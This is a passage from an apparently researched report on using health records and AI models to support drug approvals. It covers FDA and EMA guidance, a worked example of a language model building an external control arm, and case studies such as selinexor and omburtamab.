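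The failure came in the step from the records to the trial. A study of people who already had cognitive impairment would have been more relevant, but records rarely contain the repeated scores needed to measure decline. Jimeng Sun, a computer scientist who was not involved in the Mayo study, told Catherman that slow diseases without clear outcomes, like Alzheimer's, would be difficult for such methods.

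### Losartan, simvastatin and metformin

The same gap between records and trials exists for three drugs that ChatGPT suggested for Alzheimer's disease. When Yan and colleagues checked its suggestions in health records, metformin (hazard ratio 0.67), losartan (0.76) and simvastatin (0.84) were linked to fewer new diagnoses.

Trials in people who already had symptoms have given little support to the findings from records. Sano and colleagues (2011) gave simvastatin or placebo to 406 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's for 18 months and found no difference in decline. In the RADAR trial, Kehoe and colleagues (2021) gave losartan or placebo to 211 people for a year, and losartan did not slow brain shrinkage. Luchsinger and colleagues (2016) ran a pilot trial of metformin in 80 overweight people with mild cognitive impairment. Those on metformin improved more on one memory test but not on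 a broader test of thinking.

The Heart Protection Study (2002) came closer to testing whether simvastatin prevents dementia. It randomly assigned about 20,500 people at risk of heart disease to simvastatin or placebo. After five years, 0.3% of each group had developed dementia. With so few cases, the trial could not rule out the 16% reduction that Yan and colleagues found, but it showed no sign of one. None of these trials disproves the associations in records, but they do show that an association with fewer diagnoses is a poor reason to expect a treatment to work.

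### From known uses to untried ones

The most persuasive example for these methods would be a new use that researchers first noticed in records and a large trial then confirmed. Well-documented cases are hard to find. The SOUL trial comes close, but the idea came from earlier trials of injected semaglutide, and researchers used insurance claims only to predict the result.

Aspirin in bowel cancer is a better example, although the data came from long-running research cohorts, not routine records. Liao and colleagues (2012) found that patients whose tumours had a mutation in the PIK3CA gene were much less likely to die of the cancer if they took aspirin after diagnosis (hazard ratio 0.18, 0.06 to 0.61). Martling and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned patients with such mutations to aspirin or placebo in the ALASCCA trial, and aspirin roughly halved the rate of recurrence (hazard ratio 0.49,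 0.24 to 0.98). The cohort data had correctly identified a useful drug and the patients it would help, but the first estimate of the benefit was probably far too large.

Agreement rates from projects like RCT-DUPLICATE are a poor guide to how often records and trials will agree about an untried use of a drug, because most of their trials tested uses for which doctors already prescribe the drug. For those uses, claims contain many suitable patients and a sensible comparison drug. For an untried use, the patients in the records took the drug for some other reason, which may affect the outcome. There is usually no trial to check the result against either. Of the 541 papers that Wang and colleagues read in full and excluded from their review, 446 had emulated a trial that never took place.

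The share of drugs that work is also much lower among untried uses. Suppose a method passes 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. In a set of 100 late-stage trials where 60 of the drugs work, it agrees with 84 of the trials, and 92% of the drugs it passes work. Now suppose a company screens 1,000 untried uses with the same method, and 50 of them would work. The method is right about 895 of the uses, so its agreement rate rises to about 90%, but only 40 of the 135 uses it passes, or about 30%, would succeed in a trial.

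## What do drug regulators require?

The FDA and the EMA leave companies largely free to choose targets and indications, but examine a model closely once a company uses it to support an application. They do this because a company can profit from a screen of health records even if most of the drugs it selects fail in trials, but no regulator would approve drugs with such a high chance of failure.

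Most of what follows is guidance, which is not legally binding. A company may take another approach that satisfies the law, and the word "should" in an FDA guidance indicates a recommendation. Companies still have good reason to follow the guidance, because the agency that wrote it also decides whether to approve their drug.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The main American document is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), issued as a draft that January. It covers models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, from animal studies to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. It does not cover drug discovery, or AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, such as software for drafting an application, if that AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality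 or the reliability of a study.

In mid-2026 the FDA still called the guidance a draft on its public page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and it does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The final version may have a different title, because since November 2026 the FDA (2026) has written "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

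Under the draft, a company has to show that a model is credible for a particular context of use, meaning the specific role and scope of the model in answering a regulatory question. There are seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model's output is credible.
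5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do, however the company arrived at it. The risk rises with either rating, but the FDA gives no formula for combining them, so a company and a reviewer may disagree about how high it is.

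The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials everyone stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to decide which patients can go home. The decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks from images that each vial contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to dosing errors, so the decision consequence is high too. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

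The rating determines how much work the company must do in step 4. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models. For a high-risk model, it may ask for everything listed in the guidance and more, and it expects the model to meet stricter performance criteria.

### A language model in an external control arm

Suppose a company has given a new lung cancer drug to 120 patients in a trial with no comparison group. The company builds an external control arm from the health records of 600 similar patients who had standard treatment. It uses a language model to identify from their notes when each patient's cancer progressed.

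In step 1, the company asks whether the drug delays progression compared with standard treatment, because the decision at stake is whether the drug works. The company might prefer the narrower question of when each patient's cancer progressed, because an error in one patient's date sounds harmless and would make the decision consequence look smaller than it is.

In step 2, the company describes the model's role, which is to give the date of first progression for each control patient. It must also state whether anything else will contribute to that date. In this example, the company plans to use the model's dates without a human check. Doctors in the trial use scans to date progression in the treated patients, so the model affects only the control side of the comparison.

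In step 3, the model risk is high because every outcome in the control arm comes from the model, and an error could lead the FDA to approve a drug that does nothing. If the true median time to progression is six months in both groups, but the model dates progression a month too early in the control arm, that arm's median becomes five months. If the rate of progression is constant over time, medians of six and five months correspond to a hazard ratio of about 0.83, so a useless drug appears to slow the cancer. If trained staff checked every date against the chart, the model's influence would fall and the risk would probably be medium, as with the vials.

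The plan in step 4 describes the model's inputs, outputs and design, and explains why the company chose it. If the company starts from a pre-trained model, the FDA also wants to know what data that model was trained on. This will often be hard to answer for a commercial language model, because developers rarely publish full details of their training data.

The plan also sets out how the company will test the model. The FDA asks for test data independent of the development data, for example from a different health system. It also asks for a description of the reference method, including how well that method performs, and a confidence interval for every performance figure. Here, two oncologists could separately date progression using charts from hospitals whose data were not used to develop the model, and a third doctor could settle disagreements.

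The test needs enough charts to measure sensitivity precisely. Suppose the plan requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 90%. A model that finds 38 of 40 progressions has a sensitivity of 95% but fails, because the interval runs from about 83% to 99%. A model that finds 285 of 300 has the same sensitivity and passes, because the interval runs from about 92% to 97%. The plan should also limit how early or late the dates may be on average, because the typical size of the errors does not show whether they favour the drug.

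If staff will check the model's output, the FDA wants the company to test the model and the staff together. A reviewer may accept a wrong date that looks plausible, so testing the model alone would not measure how well the whole process works.

In steps 5 and 6, the company runs the test and writes a report. If it had to drop 30 charts because one hospital's scanned notes were unreadable, the report should include this. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency before running the test. Otherwise, a company could finish an expensive test and then learn that reviewers consider it too weak.

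Suppose the model finds 96% of progressions at two hospitals but only 81% at a third. In step 7, the company has several options. It can:

- add other evidence, so that less depends on the model;
- test the model more rigorously or train it on more data;
- add safeguards against errors;
- change the modelling approach;
- reject or revise the context of use.

The simplest remedy is for staff to read every chart from the third hospital. The company would also need to repeat at least part of the test if the supplier replaced the model with a new version before the real analysis.

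Passing all seven steps would show that the progression dates are good enough, but not that the 600 control patients resembled the 120 in the trial. The trial's patients may have been fitter to begin with, and the language model cannot correct for that if the notes do not include patients' fitness.

### The same model used to choose an indication

Now suppose the company has not yet decided which cancer to treat. It runs the same language model on the records of 20,000 patients with eight kinds of cancer and chooses the cancer that progresses fastest under existing treatment. The company does not have to follow any of the seven steps, because it is not producing information for a regulatory decision. If the model is wrong, the company may test its drug in a less promising cancer, but the trial will still measure the drug's effects.

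The draft guidance does not define drug discovery, and a company may choose an indication long after it has found the molecule. It is more useful to ask whether the model's output supports a regulatory decision. If the company later cites the same progression rates in an application to argue that its patients did better than expected, the guidance covers the model.

| Use of the language model | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Position under the FDA draft |
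|---|---|---|---|
| Dates progression in the control arm, with no human check | High | High | High risk |
| Dates progression in the control arm, and staff check every date | Lower | High | Probably medium risk |
| Ranks cancers so that the company can choose an indication | High | Falls mainly on the company | Outside the scope |
| Supplies the same progression rates for an application | Depends on the other evidence | Often high | Within the scope |

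Performing well at choosing an indication would not make the model credible for a control arm. If the model dated every progression a month early, the ranking of the eight cancers would stay the same, but a drug with no effect would appear to have a hazard ratio of 0.83, as in the control arm example.

### What the FDA expects of real-world data

The FDA finalised its general guidance for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Real-World Data and Real-World Evidence*, in August 2023. According to *FDA finalizes guidance on real-world evidence*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, the guidance applies to any kind of real-world data and focuses on studies in which nobody assigns the treatment. It also mentions using records to find trial participants or to supply a comparison group.

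The FDA judges data by their relevance and reliability, which it most recently defined in *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2026). Data are relevant if they contain the key facts about patients, treatments and outcomes for enough representative patients. Reliability includes accuracy, completeness and a traceable origin. Insurance claims for two million people may be accurate and complete as bills, yet irrelevant to a study of cancer progression because they do not record it. A registry that does record progression may be unreliable if half the dates are missing.

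Traceability means that someone can follow a value back to its source. If the analysis table shows that patient 212's cancer progressed on 14 March, an inspector should be able to find the original note and every change made between the note and the table. If a language model returns only a date, the inspector cannot trace it to the note. The company can fix this by storing the passage each date came from and the version of the model that extracted it, much as Fujita and Hattori propose in their certificates.

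The FDA published M14 in March 2026, replacing its 2013 guidance on safety studies. M14 came from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It mainly covers studies of side effects after approval, but the FDA says in its official notice that the recommendations also apply to studies of effectiveness.

Under M14, researchers begin with the safety concern and the research question, decide what an adequate study would need, and only then look for data. This order matters because a company that already owns a database will be tempted to choose a question to fit it. Researchers then draft a protocol and check in more detail whether the data are good enough. If not, they may have to collect new data. Finally, they complete the protocol, run the study and report the results. The FDA encourages them to consult regulators from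 early on.

M14 also calls for an estimate of how much the remaining errors could change the result. If researchers make this estimate before the study starts and find that false positives from a phenotype algorithm could hide much of a drug's effect, they can choose a better algorithm.

While checking the data, researchers may count eligible patients and calculate the overall rate of the outcome, but they should not compare outcomes between the treated and untreated groups. They should document that they made no such comparison. Otherwise they could try several databases and keep the one with the most favorable result.

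This safeguard works less well for an external control arm. Suppose patients in a trial go a median of 6.5 months without progression, and three databases of untreated patients have medians of 5, 6 and 7 months. Choosing the first database gives a hazard ratio of about 0.77, while choosing the last gives about 1.08. A company that knows its trial's result can use the overall rate in each database to work out which one will make its drug look best. The company therefore has to choose the database before anyone sees those rates.

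M14 excludes trials with external comparison groups, and it does not address AI. A company that uses a language model to build an external control arm must therefore work out its obligations from several documents, and the one on AI is still a draft. FDA officials said in June 2026 that they were receiving more submissions that use both AI and real-world evidence, Eglovitch reports.

### Does the FDA need every patient's data?

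The FDA has traditionally expected a company to submit a row of data for each patient, so that reviewers can repeat the analysis and try alternatives. In Suissa's example of inhaled steroids, a reviewer could use each patient's dates to find and correct the immortal time, which would be hidden in a summary table.

Many owners of health data cannot or will not share data on individual patients, because of privacy rules or contracts. In December 2025 the FDA relaxed its position for medical devices in *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), which superseded a 2017 version. The FDA announced that certain device submissions would no longer always need identifiable data on individual patients, and that reviewers would judge the strength of the evidence case by case. It said companies could now more easily use data from sources such as national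 cancer registries and networks of hospital records.

The announcement does not distinguish between de-identified and aggregate data, which differ greatly in value to a reviewer. A reviewer can rerun an analysis on de-identified data, which still have one row per patient but no names or other identifying details, but not on aggregate data, which contain only totals and averages. IQVIA's *FDA Updates Guidance on Real-World Evidence for Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the new guidance accepts even aggregate data if the company justifies using them, but does not lower the scientific standard. IQVIA sells health data and research services, so it benefits from wider acceptance.

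The title of the FDA's announcement refers to both drug and device applications, but for drugs the agency said only that it intended to consider a similar change. In November 2026 it asked for ideas on how to help companies submit patient-level data more effectively in drug applications, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*. This suggests that the agency still wants patient-level data and is looking for practical ways to get it. Reviewers could, for example, run their own analyses inside the data owner's secure system. For now, a company planning a drug application would be wise to secure the FDA's access to patient-level data before buying a dataset.

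### The European position

Unlike the FDA's draft, the EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI covers drug discovery. The practical difference is small because the EMA can treat discovery as low-impact. A European company could therefore use the language model to rank cancers with little interference, but would need a thorough justification for using it in a control arm.

For the large trials on which approval depends, the EMA expects developers to finalize the model and its data preparation steps before they open the data for the main analysis. This prevents them from adjusting the model until the drug looks good.

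On real-world data, the EMA does more than judge what companies submit. It can commission its own studies through DARWIN EU, the network of data partners described earlier, which gives it an independent way to check a company's claim about how common a disease is or how doctors treat it. IQVIA (2026) lists several steps from early 2026:

- In February, the EMA and national regulators reported that this work was continuing to expand.
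- In March, the EMA released a chapter on real-world data for the EU's Data Quality Framework, covering the origin, quality and traceability of data.
- Also in March, it adopted M14 and published, with the national regulators, a plan for work on data and AI up to 2028.

The two agencies' approaches to AI have become more similar. In January 2026 they published ten guiding principles for its use in drug development, which the FDA says companies "can consider". The principles include defining a clear context of use and matching the amount of testing to the risk, both of which are also central to the FDA's draft. They are too general for a company to work out from them how accurate its model must be. Eglovitch reports from the same conference that officials from both agencies said in June 2026 that such collaboration was influencing their AI policies.

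### Leadership changes at the FDA

The FDA lost several of the people behind its AI plans in 2026. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Commissioner Marty Makary, chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh and acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the Trump administration withdrew its nominee for commissioner at the last minute in November, which left the agency without a permanent head.

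Much of what Makary promoted was the FDA's own use of AI. Under him, the agency introduced Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarise reports, and announced plans for AI agents to assist with reviews and inspections. The turnover could slow those projects without changing what companies must submit.

Its effect on the rules for companies is harder to judge. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed AI work across the agency. The FDA's drug centre has had an AI council since 2024, which may provide some continuity. The agency also kept working on real-world data after Makary left, as its November request shows. But the AI guidance has been a draft for almost two years, and companies are designing trials around recommendations that could still change.

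### Too loose early and too heavy late?

Some critics think regulators demand too much when companies use health records to support approval. The FDA itself took this view under Makary, arguing in its December 2025 announcement that its past expectations had kept most real-world evidence out of applications. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *Awash in Data* (2026) that the detailed documentation the FDA still recommends for devices could limit the use of such evidence, possibly for drugs as well. A few commenters on the FDA's approach to rare disease trial design asked it to reconsider its focus on randomised trials, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*.

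Others fear that the FDA will accept too little evidence. In talks about renewing the fees that companies pay towards drug reviews, the agency recorded that some participants doubted the reliability of real-world evidence and worried that its use would spread without adequate safeguards. Some asked that it not replace randomised data. There were also questions about whether doctors know when the FDA has evaluated a drug with real-world evidence instead of a trial, which could affect how confidently they prescribe it.

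Fewer organised groups seem to complain that the rules on early decisions are too loose. The nearest example is the response to a proposed FDA pilot of AI in early-phase trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's aims and set up a governance structure with specific goals and measures. Asking for clearer rules for early trials is a more limited request than asking regulators to inspect the models that choose a target or an indication.

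More scrutiny before a trial begins may nevertheless be justified. Flawed studies of health records helped inspire the many trials of metformin in cancer, and patients in those trials might otherwise have joined a trial of a better treatment. When a study of records is the main reason for a trial, the ethics committee reviewing the trial could ask for the study's protocol and check when follow-up began. This check would have exposed the immortal time in many of the metformin studies. Requiring every discovery model to go through the seven steps would be excessive, because companies try many ideas that never reach a patient.

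The heavier demands at approval are easier to defend. When the RCT-DUPLICATE team tried to reproduce the FLAURA lung cancer trial, one of the team's analyses produced a hazard ratio that made the drug look very harmful. A reviewer who received only that ratio, without the patient counts, the balance between the groups or the treatment start dates, could have rejected a drug that works.

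## How have applications that used real-world data fared?

Few companies ask the FDA to approve a drug based on real-world evidence, and those that do have had mixed results. The agency has accepted a registry study of lung transplants and a comparison with hospital charts in a rare immune disorder. It has rejected comparisons with patients outside the trial for selinexor, a blood cancer drug, and omburtamab, a treatment for a childhood cancer. Both seemed to show a large survival benefit, which shrank or disappeared when reviewers corrected the comparisons.

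### The FDA's counts

The table combines figures from the FDA's page *Real-World Evidence Submissions to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* with the 2025 figures Walker reports in *FDA releases latest figures on real-world evidence use in regulatory submissions*. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

| FDA drug centre | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing applications decided | 4 | 1 | 10 |
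| Study protocols received | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| Protocols meant to meet obligations after approval | 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Protocols meant to support a new drug or a label change | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In 2025, the FDA decided ten applications that included real-world evidence. It approved five, and the evidence contributed to four of those approvals. It declined to approve four others in their present form and refused to accept one for review. The FDA does not identify the applications in these figures, and it counts them whether or not the real-world evidence affected the decision. Some of the five failures may therefore have had other causes, such as a problem at a factory.

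Most of the new protocols were for studies that companies had to do for the FDA after an approval. The seven meant to support a new drug or a label change are more important, because there were none in the previous two years.

The counts leave out most uses of health records, such as choosing an indication or planning a trial. A study counts under the criteria in the FDA's *Real-World Evidence Submissions to the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research* only if it serves as main or confirmatory evidence of effectiveness, provides necessary safety data, or meets an obligation after approval. The FDA's biologics centre, which handles gene therapies and vaccines, keeps a separate count. It decided on no such applications in 2023, two in 2024 and none in 2025.

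The figures cannot give a success rate for protocols either, because a study that begins in 2025 may not lead to an application for years.

*Real‐World Evidence in New Drug and Biologics License Application Approvals* (Innes, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found five approvals by the drug centre in fiscal years 2020 to 2022 in which real-world evidence helped to show that the drug worked. All five were for rare diseases, according to Eglovitch's *Study: FDA approved five drugs to treat rare diseases using RWE* (2025). With two more in 2023, one in 2024 and the four from 2025, the total for the six years is 12.

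### Three applications that succeeded

A company can avoid most confounding by assigning treatment at random and using records only to measure outcomes. In December 2022 the FDA approved tocilizumab (Actemra), an antibody that reduces inflammation, for adults in hospital with COVID-19. According to the FDA's *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*, the approval rested partly on a randomised trial that used national death records to count deaths within 28 days. If the same share of deaths had been missing from the records for each group, the ratio between the death rates would not have changed.

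Tacrolimus, the transplant drug described earlier, had no randomised trial in lung patients. Its maker, Astellas, used a registry of all US lung transplants from 1999 to 2017 and added deaths from Social Security records. Of 15,478 adults who left hospital on tacrolimus and another drug, mycophenolate, an estimated 90.9% were alive with a working transplant a year later (Astellas, 2021). The study compared such results with the known outcomes of transplant patients who receive little or no treatment to suppress the immune system. Healio's *FDA approves Prograf to prevent organ rejection in lung transplant recipients* (2021) describes the improvement as "dramatic".

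The 90.9% figure overstates success because it excludes patients who died before going home. But even if a fifth of patients had died in hospital, about 73% of all patients would still have reached one year with a working transplant. The body normally rejects a transplanted lung without drugs to prevent it, so differences between patients could hardly explain the result.

Researchers could not tell from the registry how much of the benefit came from tacrolimus rather than the drugs taken with it. Trials in other transplants helped to answer that question. In May 2026, Motiur Rahman, an epidemiologist at the FDA, gave further reasons for the approval (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers examples of RWE being used to secure drug approval*). Doctors already had long experience with the drug, and Astellas had discussed the study's design with the agency several times. Astellas also gave the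 FDA patient-level data and its code, so staff could check the data and repeat the analysis.

The decision on emapalumab (Gamifant) was closer. The company tested it in 39 patients with macrophage activation syndrome, in which an overactive immune system damages the organs, after steroids had failed or caused too much harm. The trial had no comparison group. The company had planned to show that more than 40% of patients recovered completely, but the result was borderline (p = 0.056). The FDA therefore recommended finding a control group, and the company built one from patient charts at nine centres in North America and Europe.

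The company built this control group after it knew the trial's result. That is normally a serious weakness, but it mattered less here because patients rarely recover completely once steroids have failed. FDA reviewers found the two groups similar enough to compare, despite some limitations, and the controls fared as the reviewers expected for patients with this disease. The reviewers also had evidence that the drug works in a closely related condition. The FDA approved the new use in June 2025.

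The FDA can also accept records for one purpose and reject them for another. Before approving Onapgo, a continuous infusion of the Parkinson's drug apomorphine, it wanted more safety data on high doses taken for at least a year. The company added European records of 63 patients to data on 11 patients from its trials, and none of the 74 had a documented serious adverse event. The FDA accepted the records as part of the safety evidence but judged them too limited to put on the drug's label. That seems right, because people with advanced Parkinson's often have serious medical problems, so their complete absence suggests poor recording. Even with perfect records, zero events in 74 patients could not rule out a true rate of about 4%.

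### Selinexor

Karyopharm gave selinexor and a steroid to 122 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had stopped responding to three main classes of drugs. The cancer responded in about 25% of them. The trial had no comparison group, so the company compared the patients' survival with that of 64 patients in Flatiron's health records. Median survival was 9.5 months with selinexor and 3.7 months for the patients in the records. The hazard ratio for death was 0.41, which would mean the drug cut the death rate by more than half.

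The FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2019) explains why FDA staff did not believe Karyopharm's comparison of its trial patients with Flatiron patients. Karyopharm measured survival in both groups from when an earlier treatment ended or failed. Trial patients had to survive from that point until they received selinexor, a period known as immortal time. The first death or loss to follow-up in the trial came after about 1.2 months, by which time about 22% of the Flatiron patients had already died or been lost to follow-up. More than 40% of the Flatiron patients never received another treatment, and some may have been too ill for one.

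The entry criteria also favoured the drug. The trial excluded patients whom doctors expected to live less than four months, and median survival in the Flatiron group was shorter than that. The trial also required adequate blood counts, which the Flatiron comparison did not. A standard score of how well patients could function was missing for 31% of the Flatiron group, and Karyopharm's analysis grouped these patients with the fittest.

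The mean time since diagnosis was 78 months for the trial patients and 42 months for the Flatiron patients, and the trial patients had tried more drugs. These differences might suggest that the trial patients were sicker, but FDA reviewers pointed out that they could have been less sick, because people who survive for years with myeloma may have a slower form of it.

The reviewers asked for a new analysis that started the clock at the next treatment, and then applied three of the trial's entry criteria themselves:

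| Comparison | Selinexor patients | Flatiron patients | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first submitted | 122 | 64 | 0.41 (0.26–0.65) |
| Clock starts at the next treatment | 64 | 37 | 0.49 (0.26–0.91) |
| Also requires adequate blood counts and an earlier alkylating drug | 64 | 13 | 0.63 (0.25–1.58) |

The comparison group in the last row had only 13 patients, too few to show whether selinexor prolongs life. Their median survival was longer than the selinexor group's, 12.6 months against 10.4, even though the hazard ratio still favoured selinexor.

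The FDA first learned of Karyopharm's study when it received the finished report. Reviewers had not seen a protocol in advance, so they could not tell whether the company had changed its plan after seeing the data. They concluded that the comparison was inadequate even as context for the trial's survival results.

In February 2019 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for a randomised trial of selinexor, according to Healio's *FDA advisory committee calls for more data on selinexor* (2019). Karyopharm then submitted early data from that trial. In July the FDA granted accelerated approval, which requires a later study to confirm the benefit, for a narrower group of patients who had run out of other treatments. The approval relied on how often tumours responded and on the new trial data, not on the health records.

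### Omburtamab

Omburtamab is a radioactive antibody for children whose neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue, has returned in the brain or its lining. Doctors infuse it into the fluid around the brain. At one New York hospital, 94 children received it after other treatments, and 54% were alive three years after the relapse. The developer, Y-mAbs, compared them with 79 children in a German cancer registry, of whom 15% were alive after three years.

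In its briefing document for an advisory committee, the FDA (2022) showed that the New York children had received much more treatment before omburtamab:

| Treatment after the relapse | Share of New York children | German children | Median survival of the German children |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of surgery, radiation and chemotherapy | 100% | 79 | 9.9 months |
| Radiation and at least one of the others | 91% | 35 | 16.0 months |
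| All three | 76% | 21 | 29.8 months |

Among the German children who had all three treatments, 38% were alive after three years. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that if the German children had received all three as often as the New York children did, their overall three-year survival would have been about 30% instead of 15%. Some of that difference may not be due to the treatments, because children who died soon after the relapse had no time to receive all three.

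The time periods differed too. More than half of the German children had relapsed before the first New York patient did in September 2005. The FDA had encouraged Y-mAbs to include these older cases to enlarge the sample, but treatment had since improved. Median survival in the registry was 9.6 months for the earlier relapses and 15.7 months for the later ones.

The comparison also included immortal time, because the New York children had to survive until their first dose to be counted as treated. The company measured survival from the last type of treatment before omburtamab, and these children received their first dose a median of 3.1 months later. In the German group, 30% died within 3.1 months of the same starting point.

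FDA statisticians then limited the comparison to later relapses and to children who had received radiation and at least one other treatment. They also measured the New York children's survival from the first dose of omburtamab. This left 77 New York children and 17 German ones, with a hazard ratio for death of 1.02 (0.48 to 2.16). The apparent benefit disappeared, but the interval is wide enough that the drug could have halved the death rate or doubled it.

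Y-mAbs had little other evidence. In a second trial, 7 of 20 children with visible tumours appeared to respond, but later scans did not confirm three of these responses. The two radiologists who read the scans disagreed about each of the seven children, so a third decided.

All 16 committee members voted that the company had not shown that omburtamab improves survival. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), a few of them recommended a target trial emulation. That would have fixed the starting date but could not have made the patients comparable. Most of the New York children had radiation to the whole brain and spine, and none of the German children did, so the groups had no overlap on a treatment that may strongly affect survival.

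Y-mAbs (2022) announced on 1 December that the FDA had declined to approve the drug. RARE Daily's *FDA Rejects’ Y-mAbs’ Rare Pediatric Cancer Drug* (2022) reports that the agency recommended a meeting to discuss an adequate and well-controlled trial.

### What the accepted applications had in common

Patients given tacrolimus or emapalumab had outcomes that similar patients rarely have without effective treatment. The external comparison group did not have to match the treated group exactly, because no realistic mix of patients would have done as well without the drug. In neuroblastoma, some children survived for three years without omburtamab, and how many did so depended on their other treatment and the decade. A convincing comparison would have needed a much larger effect or much more similar groups.

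An objective outcome helps, but it isn't sufficient. Both rejected comparisons used death, which is as objective as an outcome can be. The disagreement was over when to start counting survival time and who was in each group, not over when the patients had died.

Complete registries make it easier to find a fair comparison. The tacrolimus registry covers every US lung transplant. The registry used for abatacept, which was approved in 2021 to prevent a complication of stem cell transplants, covers every US stem cell transplant from a donor. Neither company could pick hospitals with flattering results. Karyopharm, by contrast, left out Flatiron patients who had received key myeloma drugs in a clinical trial, although they were probably the most similar to the patients in its own trial. According to *FDA official updates on advancing RWE program, lists common reasons for rejection* (Eglovitch,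 2025), mixed patient populations are among the common reasons the FDA turns down proposals for its advice programme on real-world evidence.

Data that reviewers can trace and reanalyse are valuable to both companies and regulators. The FDA used such data to confirm the tacrolimus result and to find the errors in the selinexor comparison. Early discussions with the agency help only if the company can act on the answers. Y-mAbs met the FDA several times, and the agency repeatedly warned that the German patients might not be a suitable comparison. The company resubmitted its application before reaching agreement with the FDA on what it should contain.

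Successful applications usually had independent support besides the real-world data. In April 2025, the FDA widened the approved use of osilodrostat, a drug that lowers the hormone cortisol. The main evidence was an earlier controlled trial in a related form of the disease, and a study of French medical records was one of four kinds of confirmatory evidence.

The agency sometimes accepts a larger role for records in very rare diseases. In November 2025 it approved Kygevvi for TK2 deficiency, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. The main evidence was a comparison of survival between 78 treated and 78 untreated patients, matched by age group at the onset of symptoms. Data on many of the treated patients also came from medical charts or from a programme that gave them the drug before approval.

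### How much of this used AI?

Almost all the public evidence suggests that these applications used conventional methods. The FDA's table of approvals doesn't mention AI or machine learning in its entries for these drugs. The emapalumab control data came from chart abstraction. For selinexor, Flatiron's abstraction team reviewed the patients' documents, and Karyopharm then used propensity score weights. The omburtamab analysis used similar weights.

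Companies may still have used AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. The FDA counts studies by purpose, data source and design, but has no category for AI-derived variables. Anindita Saha, who works on digital health at the agency, told a conference in June 2026 that the drug and biologics centres had received more than 1,000 submissions with some element of AI, up from one in 2016. Eglovitch reports that these include uses in laboratory research and manufacturing, as well as in selecting trial patients, defining endpoints and predicting outcomes. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many companies applied AI to health records. Saha said that some of the details are confidential and that the agency was looking for a way to share more.

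FDA leaders have mostly described using AI on real-world data as a future benefit. In *Regulatory Submissions with Real-World Evidence*, Brenner (2025) told a workshop that it "can generate insights at scale" but named no application that had used it. No approval described here is publicly known to have depended on a variable that an AI model extracted from health records.

AI might have improved the selinexor comparison a little, but it would not have fixed the company's choice of starting date. A language model could have searched the notes for the missing scores for how well patients functioned, or found more patients who met the trial's criteria.
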